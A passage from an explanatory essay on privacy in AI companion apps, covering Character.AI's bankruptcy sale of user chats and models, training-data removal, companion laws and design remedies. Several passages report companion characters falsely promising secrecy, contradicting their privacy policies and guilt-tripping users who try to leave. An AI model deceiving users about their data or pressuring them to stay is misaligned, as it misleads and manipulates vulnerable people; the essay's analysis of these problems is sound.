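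Character Technologies also asked to keep its bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 24 November on condition that the company name the backer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

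The auction followed on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published the next day, the company reported that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part was $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had offered. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform instead.

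Neither sale is final. The court had not ruled on them by 5 December and has moved the hearing to 7 and 8 December. Character Technologies expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

### What the buyer would get

The winning bid covers the brand, the website and apps, the AI models and the users' information. That information includes chats, profiles, IP addresses and other metadata that may reveal a user's location, and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. The states count more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Consumer Federation of America told the judge that the company also holds voice recordings, photos and videos that users uploaded.

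The states allege that the chats include explicit sexual conversations that characters drew both children and adults into. They also allege that other chats contain what users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The second allegation would surprise few people who have read the research on companion users.

Character Technologies denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will run the platform, and that the information is moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a serious argument, because the platform would have closed without a buyer. Ma and colleagues interviewed people with AI partners, and most wanted to preserve their chats after a relationship ended. A Character.AI user who feels the same way may prefer a sale to losing the character.

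The argument is not a reason for the contract to let the buyer do anything else with the data. A buyer that just wanted to keep the service running would lose little by promising to use the chats only for that. The company's press release describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but that is a weak safeguard unless the judge writes the commitment into the order.

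Under the terms the company announced, the buyer won't receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. This meets one of the states' main demands, but the exclusion could miss some children's chats. The states believe the company may have recorded many children as adults, and an exclusion based on recorded ages would miss them. It might also miss people who have since turned 18. For example, a 19-year-old who told a character about her eating disorder at 15 would now have an adult account containing those chats. The states' objection covers such chats because it refers to the user's age when she wrote them, while the announcement refers only to under-18 accounts. The announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the excluded data.

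The price suggests that each account is worth little to a buyer. Excluding minors, there are about 19 million American accounts. Even if the whole $32 million were for those accounts, and none of it for the brand, the software or users abroad, that would be about $1.70 each, less than people in Zou's survey would have paid every month to keep their chats out of training.

### How it compares with 23andMe

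Character.AI's sale resembles that of the genetic testing company 23andMe, a more recent case than Toysmart's. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held the DNA data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed the data to be transferred in a bankruptcy but said the policy would continue to apply afterwards. The court appointed an ombudsman, and in June 2025 it approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe. The non-profit promised to keep the privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. Several states had argued that the sale should require each customer's consent.

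| | Toysmart | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on transfers | Never to third parties | Allowed, with the policy still applying | Allowed by one clause, in tension with another |
| Who took over the data | Nobody | A non-profit led by a founder | A new company backed by an investment firm, if the court approves |
| Buyer's duties to users | None needed, as the list was destroyed | Keep the policy and honour deletion | None in the contract, according to the states |

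The 23andMe case shows that a court may approve the sale of very sensitive data without requiring new consent from every customer, provided the buyer agrees to keep the old privacy promises. It therefore strengthens Character.AI's case for transferring users' chats but weakens its case for doing so without conditions. The 2000 settlement with Toysmart, which the states thought too generous, would also have required the buyer to follow the old privacy policy.

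Wojcicki's non-profit bought a DNA database that customers had mostly finished adding to. The buyer of Character.AI would take over a service where people are still confiding in characters, some of which have promised them confidentiality. That difference bears on the buyer's duties. Users who return in January may not notice any change.

### Does deleting chats reach the models?

Even if the judge ordered Character Technologies to delete every child's chat before the sale, the buyer would still get the models, which may have been trained on those chats. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model slightly in response to each passage, so the effect of one conversation is spread across the model and mixed with the effects of everything else. Deleting the chat doesn't change those numbers. The reliable way to remove its influence is to go back to a version of the model that had not been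 trained on it and train again without it.

It is unclear which chats the company trained on. Jones points out that the company acknowledges in its own documentation that it uses people's interactions for training and that the data may contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without verified parental consent, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. The states' filings offer a way to find out, because Character Technologies apparently told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones wants someone to review those records before any sale.

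The states asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. The commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to destroy the models and algorithms it had built with biometric information from users' pictures. The 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo concerned a weight-loss app for children. The companies had to destroy specified children's data and any models built with personal information they had collected through the app from children under 13.

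Kurbo is the closer match, because Kentucky's allegation also concerns young children and missing parental consent. But both orders were settlements, so they bind only the companies that signed them, and no court decided after a contested trial that the law required the models to be destroyed. Both also came from a regulator enforcing consumer law, whereas the job of a bankruptcy judge deciding whether to approve a sale includes getting money for creditors. Judge Shannon could block the sale of particular models, or make the sale conditional on retraining them, without ordering anyone to destroy a model.

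The Consumer Federation of America has also raised this remedy. Its director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, argued in a letter to the judge dated 12 November that users' chats are built into the company's models and that there is "precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement". Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) describes the letter, which did not ask the court for a particular order.

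In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models trained on personal data. Under the opinion, such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, regulators may order it to correct this, including by deleting the whole model. The order must be proportionate, so they probably wouldn't require deletion over a few unlawful chats among billions of lawful texts.

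Under the opinion, a company that takes over another developer's model should also make an appropriate check on whether the developer broke the law in training it, and regulators can consider how well it did this. For European users' data, Smirks and Pangs therefore couldn't simply say that Character Technologies had trained the models. American law has no general equivalent, and the exclusion of under-18 accounts doesn't cover what the models may have learned from them.

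Disney's licence could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Character Technologies told the court that Disney was not buying personally identifiable information, which seems right in the ordinary sense of the term. It is unclear whether the licensed technology includes any model trained on users' chats. If it does, Disney could receive something derived from those chats without receiving the chats themselves.

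## What would narrow the gap?

A judge can attach conditions to the sale of a bankrupt company, but users of other apps depend on operators to change how their apps work or on lawmakers to require it. The proposals range from characters that answer privacy questions truthfully to a legal duty like a therapist's, and they address different parts of the gap. A truthful character would remove a privacy discrepancy, for example, but its operator could keep training models on every message.

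### What the companion laws cover

Lawmakers began by addressing whether users know they are talking to a machine. New York's Article 47, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that the companion is an AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes it as a law about disclosures and safety protocols.

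Oregon and Washington have passed AI companion laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison Chart*, calls them a next generation because they also cover design and the ways apps keep people engaged. The law firm Spencer Fane lists what these laws share with California's: AI disclosure, crisis referrals, protections for minors and a right for individuals to sue. The list does not include limits on what operators may do with the chats.

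The EU's AI Act also concentrates on disclosure. Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, starting on 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. The GDPR separately governs personal data. Telling users that the character is software does little for their privacy, since most companion users already know it.

Two newer American statutes do govern the conversations, but they protect only people under 18. The table compares them with the others, including the draft rules on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025. The final wording of those rules may differ.

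| Law | Start | Telling users it is an AI | Main rules beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Required | Self-harm protocols |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Required if users could be misled | Self-harm protocols |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, as adopted | Required unless obvious | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Oregon SB 1546, Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Required | Crisis referrals, protections for minors |
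| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Companion may not pose as human to minors | Limits on using what a minor disclosed earlier |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Required, repeatedly, for children | No sale of children's chat data, and narrow limits on other uses |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Not set in the draft's data rules | Required | Separate consent for training, and a way to delete chats |

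Adults could benefit from Adam's Law only if operators gave everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either do this or determine every user's age. Few are likely to extend the protections to everyone, because the children's rules also forbid simulating romantic interest and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, which is what many of these apps sell. Operators that exclude minors avoid the data rules altogether. Many adults may therefore have to prove their age to one more company without gaining any new protection for their chats.

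According to the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), operators must offer at least one age check that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may not use information collected for the check for anything else, and they must delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it.

Both states' definitions cover more than companion apps. Eichen and Leong expect California's to capture some general chatbots, and The Business Council (2026) objected that New York's bill covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The objection is reasonable for software that nobody confides in. But some people also treat ChatGPT as a partner, so a law limited to apps sold as companions would miss some of the most intimate chats.

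### Characters that answer truthfully

An operator could remove most privacy discrepancies with existing software. When the app detected that a user was asking what really happens to her data, it would pause the character and search the current privacy policy for the relevant passage. The model would then answer from that passage, visibly out of role, with a link to the text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. For common questions such as "Can anyone read this?", the operator could skip the model and show a fixed answer that its lawyers have checked.

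The closest test used a browser extension rather than a companion app. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, gave 22 people in Germany a tool called PRISMe, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated a website's privacy policy and answered questions about it. Participants tried it on a news site, PayPal, four online bookshops and sites of their own choice. The researchers checked all 368 answers and found problems in 60 (16.3%).

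| Problem | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, because part of the policy had not loaded | 13 |
| Repeated the policy's reassuring marketing language | 12 |
| Left out relevant information unless the user asked for it explicitly | 12 |
| Too generic to be useful | 8 |
| Contained invented information | 5 |
| Missed links or settings, because the tool read only plain text | 4 |

Only 1.4% of the answers contained invented information, whereas the audited AI boyfriends contradicted their policies in about 11 of 16 replies. The studies counted different things on different services, but the large difference suggests that giving the model the document would solve much of the problem. One invention was still potentially harmful because the model recommended a less privacy-friendly service.

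The answers that repeated marketing language are more worrying for companion apps. A model working from an operator's text tends to pick up its tone, and "we value your privacy" would probably be more persuasive from a character playing a devoted boyfriend. This is a good reason for the companion to step out of role to explain the policy instead of paraphrasing it in character.

Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) then reran the questions with retrieval in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, and the invented content disappeared. Some questions that went beyond the policy now got a reply saying that it did not provide enough context. That would frustrate some users, but a companion user who asked who reads her chats would at least learn that the operator had made no commitment on this.

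A truthful character can only be as accurate as the policy. If the app sends data to a tracker that the policy leaves out, the character will leave it out too. This remedy therefore makes what the character says match the policy, but doesn't make the policy match what the app does.

None of the American companion laws specifically requires truthful answers about data. New York's Article 48 bars a companion from suggesting to a minor that it is human and from encouraging secrecy about the conversations. Its list of unsafe features does not include falsely claiming that nobody else can see a conversation, although the attorney general may add deceptive features by regulation. For adults, the main tool against such claims is still the general law against deceiving consumers.

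Operators can leave the scene alone and put a short correction beneath the character's reply. This would partly answer the usual objection that stepping out of role spoils the fiction people came for. The software would sometimes add a correction needlessly, because "Promise you won't tell anyone?" may be a line addressed to a spy in a story. That is a small annoyance compared with a false promise of secrecy to someone about to send a photo.

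### Notices when the user discloses something

Suppose the woman who has hidden losing her job types, "I'm back on antidepressants." Before the message leaves her phone, the app could show her that it mentions her health, how long the operator will keep it and which companies may receive it. She could then send it, send it without saving it, or edit it. This would address the gap between how intimate the chat feels and what the privacy policy allows, while she can still decide what to share.

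Azam and colleagues argue that privacy protection should continue throughout a user's relationship with the app instead of relying on consent at sign-up. They want reminders during intimate use and options to turn off memory, exclude intimate material from reuse and make the app forget particular subjects. They draw on earlier research that found privacy notices work best when they are timely and let people act.

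The evidence that such notices change behaviour is modest. In their review of older tools, Freiberger and colleagues describe PrivacyInjector, which displayed parts of a privacy policy beside the web features they concerned. It helped people make decisions but didn't significantly change how concerned they were about privacy. Another tool, CLEAR, is closer to what a companion app would need because it assesses the risk of sensitive data that people type into AI prompts.

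PRISMe summed up each policy with a coloured smiley. One participant said "a sad face like that does something to me emotionally", and others thought they might be more careful about whom they trusted with their data. All 22 participants rarely or never read privacy policies, so the tool reached people the policies had not. But the study observed them only in a supervised session of 60 to 90 minutes, and several mentioned how hard habits are to change.

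Repeated notices are easy to ignore. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that the apps it examined showed one unchanging notice about AI, at sign-up and at the bottom of the chat. The researchers expect people to stop noticing it after weeks of use, and they propose pop-ups based on time or on the intensity of the messages. People would also stop noticing a data notice on every intimate message, since one evening's chat might trigger dozens. An app could instead show a notice the first time a user raised each kind of subject, such as health, sex, money or another person's secrets, so that she would see only a handful over the whole relationship.

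A notice also requires software to recognise that a message is sensitive. If the operator does this on its own servers and stores the result, it creates a searchable label, such as "depression", for someone who may never have used the word. The check should therefore run on the phone, or the operator should discard the result immediately.

The most serious objection to showing privacy notices during a conversation concerns people in danger. If a user writes that she can't see the point of going on, the app should offer help first and leave the privacy notice for later, because a warning about data retention might stop her from saying more. For all users, a better notice gives more information but no more control if their only choices are to accept or stop talking.

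American laws on AI companions require repeated notices about the AI but not about the data. SB 243 required a break reminder every three hours for known minors, and Adam's Law replaces it with usage reminders and periodic notices that the child is talking to an AI. The GDPR requires companies to inform people when collecting their data, which operators generally try to satisfy with a privacy policy at sign-up.

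### Limits that hold whatever the user accepts

If consent at sign-up is weak, the law can limit what operators do even when users have tapped "agree". Adam's Law takes this approach for children. According to the text at CalMatters (2026), an operator may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. The operator may use or share it only as needed to provide or maintain the service the child requested, to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, or to comply with the law or defend legal claims.

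The statute does not mention model training in that list. An operator could argue that it has to train on chats to "maintain" the service. The stronger reading is that a child who sends a message has requested a reply, and the operator can reply without training on the message. Training a filter that detects suicidal messages would fit the safety purpose better. California's attorney general or the courts will probably have to decide which kinds of training the statute allows.

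The law is more precise about advertising. Operators may not use personal information from a child's chat to target adverts. They may still choose adverts by age, approximate location, device, or an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session, as long as they do not build a profile. An operator could therefore show an advert for running shoes to a child who mentions wanting them, but should not show a child an advert for diet pills because she mentions hating her body.

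Some stronger limits did not become law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft of the law that defined an "ephemeral mode", in which the operator would permanently delete a conversation within 48 hours, but the enacted definitions do not include it. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have limited training on children's personal information, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, he supported the bill's aim but objected to the breadth of its restrictions on conversational AI.

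New York limits memory instead. For minors, a companion may not use information about health, well-being or personal matters that the user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. If a 15-year-old mentions a panic attack in the evening, the character should not be able to bring it up the next morning. Governor Kathy Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" such information (quoted in LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), but the statute restricts its use in the conversation, so an operator could apparently still store it.

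That rule may also make the companion less safe. If a user mentions not eating on Monday and again on Thursday, a character that cannot connect the two remarks cannot detect the pattern, although separate safety software might. Adam's Law is more flexible. It requires memory to be off by default for children, lets parents change the setting, and excludes information needed for the child's safety from its definition of memory.

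New York's penalties go further than California's data rules. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that they could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. The bill also lets the attorney general seek destruction of any algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy that the Federal Trade Commission had obtained through settlements. The statute mainly regulates what the chatbot generates, so it is less clear which data an operator would obtain unlawfully. LaCasse quotes Gluck's criticism that the prohibited behaviours are worded so broadly that ordinary responsiveness is hard to distinguish from a violation.

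The GDPR covers adults in Europe, but operators can choose legal grounds for using data that don't require consent. AI Accountability Lab found that Replika's policies presented AI training as necessary for the contract, which gave users no say, and that Linky's had a similar clause. Replika's November 2026 policy lets Europeans object to training. A rule requiring opt-in consent would stop operators from changing users' rights by switching legal grounds.

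Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that limits on data collection are no longer enough. A system may infer from a user's tone, hesitations and recurring themes that she is lonely or easily persuaded, even if she never says so. The law should therefore address whether the system needed to draw a sensitive inference and whether the company used it to influence her behaviour.

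Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 already narrows part of the gap. It protects health information that a company infers from other data, for adults as well as children, and generally requires consent for uses beyond the service requested. The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition are narrower. They cover systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they don't apply when a company infers sadness from typed messages.

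A companion has to infer some things to reply tactfully, so banning inference would be unworkable. Lawmakers could instead forbid storing a guess about someone's mood or using it to time an offer. Enforcement would be difficult because a model can act on an inference without storing it.

Operators' main objection to these limits is that real conversations make their models better and safer, and that free apps need income. Opt-in training still lets willing adults contribute their conversations. Anthropic's decision to abandon opt-in training in 2025 may mean that too few users volunteered. That would be a real loss for the company, but it would also suggest what users prefer.

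Legal limits do little if nobody can check compliance. Adam's Law requires existing chatbots to have an independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years. The auditor must describe the operator's internal controls on children's data and certify the report under penalty of perjury. These audits could reveal some differences between an operator's documents and its practices that recordings of a phone's traffic miss. However, the public will see only a high-level summary, and the auditor's right of access covers documentation but not necessarily the servers.

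### Designs that make the promise true

An operator could also make "it's just you and me" nearly accurate, most simply by running the model on the user's phone. The main constraint is the model's size. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits, which a good phone can hold. A model ten times larger would need 35 gigabytes, more than a phone's working memory, so an on-device companion will usually be less fluent than one on a server.

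Ordinary end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, doesn't solve the problem when the recipient is the operator's own model. Some companies use sealed hardware instead, as Apple has done since 2024 with Private Cloud Compute for its own AI features. It works roughly like this:

1. The server runs the model in a protected area of the chip that its administrators cannot look into.
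2. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running there.
3. The user's phone compares the statement with a public list and refuses to connect if they differ.
4. The phone encrypts the message with a key that only the protected area can use.
5. The server returns the reply and keeps no copy.

A companion also needs memory, which the phone could store or encrypt with a key the operator does not have. Users would still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access to protected hardware have repeatedly found ways to attack it.

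These designs change what the app does, regardless of what its policy allows. They do not automatically remove trackers, so an app with a local model could still report when its user was awake and talking. Chats kept on a phone are also safer from the company but more exposed to a suspicious husband, as Replika's crash logs show. Kwesi and colleagues' survey suggests that users are not yet asking for local processing.

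The strongest objection is that an operator that can't read chats can't monitor them for danger. Software on the phone or inside the protected area can partly address this by recognising a message about suicide and showing a crisis line without telling anyone. California's SB 243 requires operators to report on their crisis measures but bars them from including identifiers or personal information. A phone could add one to a total for these reports without revealing who had written what.

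The harder cases need a person or a record:

- **Alerts.** If a child is in imminent danger, Adam's Law lets the operator either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A sealed app could do either automatically, but no employee could check for a false alarm before a parent received it.
- **Evidence.** Once an operator has notified a parent, or knows that its chatbot contributed to a child's death or serious self-harm, it must preserve the relevant conversation for at least three years. An operator without the text or the key could not do so.
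- **Faults in the model.** An operator that reads no conversations may not notice that an update has made its characters encourage self-harm.

Voluntary reporting would help with the last problem, since a user could choose to send the operator a disturbing exchange. Testing before release, which Adam's Law requires for children's chatbots, would also help. Neither would replace monitoring for a child who is hiding the conversation. It would be sensible to allow sealed companions for adults and accept closer supervision for children, but operators would still need to know who is a child, so this would not avoid the loss of privacy from age checks.

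### A real way out

People can hardly reconsider their consent if leaving is difficult or has no effect. Azam and colleagues recommend that apps clearly distinguish between hiding, archiving and deleting a chat, switching off memory, and preventing future contact. A proper exit would let users do each of these separately and download a copy first, and would give them a date by which the operator would erase its own copy.

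The characters can be an obstacle. AI Accountability Lab found that the companions in the five apps it studied often responded with hurt or confusion when users wanted to leave, and asked them to justify leaving. Its researchers counted 276 manipulative design choices by going through the apps' screens, but they couldn't tell from this how many worked on users.

Current and proposed laws cover some of what users need to leave an app. The GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their data and, in many cases, to have it erased. California's AB 656 requires clear account deletion without manipulative obstacles, but only for certain social media platforms (EPIC, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Washington restricts manipulative engagement techniques used on minors, including requests for purchases to maintain the relationship. Adam's Law requires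 push notifications to be off by default for children, and reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. China's draft would require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy exit and stop when the user asks.

Companies are sometimes legally required to keep data that users want deleted. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news organisations suing it over copyright wanted them as possible evidence. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Adam's Law likewise forbids operators from deleting a child's account while it is connected with a preserved self-harm record. An accurate exit screen would mention such exceptions.

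Deleted chats can also survive in a trained model. Azam and colleagues suggest machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data, though it is simpler never to train on the chats. One unlearning method, published by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021, divides the training data into separate portions and trains a model on each. To remove one person's conversation, the company retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 equal portions, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But each model is trained on less data, which tends to make it worse, a serious drawback for language models because they need enormous amounts of text.

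Many users, like most of those Ma and colleagues interviewed, will not want to delete anything. Export serves them better and makes it easier to move a character to another app. But it also leaves a full transcript of the user's private conversations in a downloads folder, so the app should offer to encrypt the file.

### A duty of loyalty

The most ambitious remedy would give operators duties to their users similar to those a therapist owes a patient. Lawyers distinguish confidentiality, which limits who receives a secret, from loyalty, which also limits what the person holding it may do with it. An operator could keep a user's messages from outsiders but work out from them that she is most likely to buy a subscription when she feels low, and make its offers then. This would respect confidentiality but breach loyalty, because the operator would be using her secrets against her.

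Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea of "information fiduciaries" in 2016. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, is legally required to act in another person's interest. Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar duties because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and cannot see what they do. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog defended a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Companion apps fit the argument better than most online services because their operators advertise trust.

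Such a duty would address all three parts of the gap. It would bring users' expectations closer to the truth whatever the terms allowed, penalise reassuring lies from the character, and apply to what the operator did as well as what it wrote. It would also cover practices that lawmakers had not foreseen. The companion statutes impose no duty this general. The nearest equivalent, California's limits on using children's data, is a list of permitted purposes.

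Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known criticism in 2019. They argued that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so a business that profits from holding people's attention cannot easily put users first. They also feared that a mild duty would make such businesses look respectable and distract from stronger regulation. Defenders can reply that hospitals also have owners, and that a statute can put patients' interests first. But a hospital earns money by treating people, whereas an operator that sells adverts or subscriptions may earn more the longer a lonely user stays.

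Loyalty is also hard to define when users differ about what is in their interests. One person may enjoy a character that begs her not to go, while another finds it manipulative. An operator with a broad duty to serve a user's "best interests" might monitor her more closely to work out what is good for her, then decide that she should see the character less. A narrower duty would avoid this by prohibiting specific conflicts of interest, such as using confessions to set prices or choose adverts, and leaving decisions about the relationship to the user.

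In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that generally prevents federal courts from compelling disclosure of what patients tell their psychotherapists. Companion users have no such established privilege, and contracts and product design cannot supply one, so a spouse's divorce lawyer could try to obtain their chats. But extending the privilege to them might keep evidence from families who sue operators over a user's death, unless the law let the user's representatives waive it.

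Therapists accept these duties along with training, a licence and the risk of losing it. A legally confidential companion without a therapist's competence might attract more disclosures from people in distress and still answer them badly. Lawmakers could reasonably impose confidentiality on operators and still forbid their characters to pose as therapists, as the attorneys general demanded in Character.AI's case.
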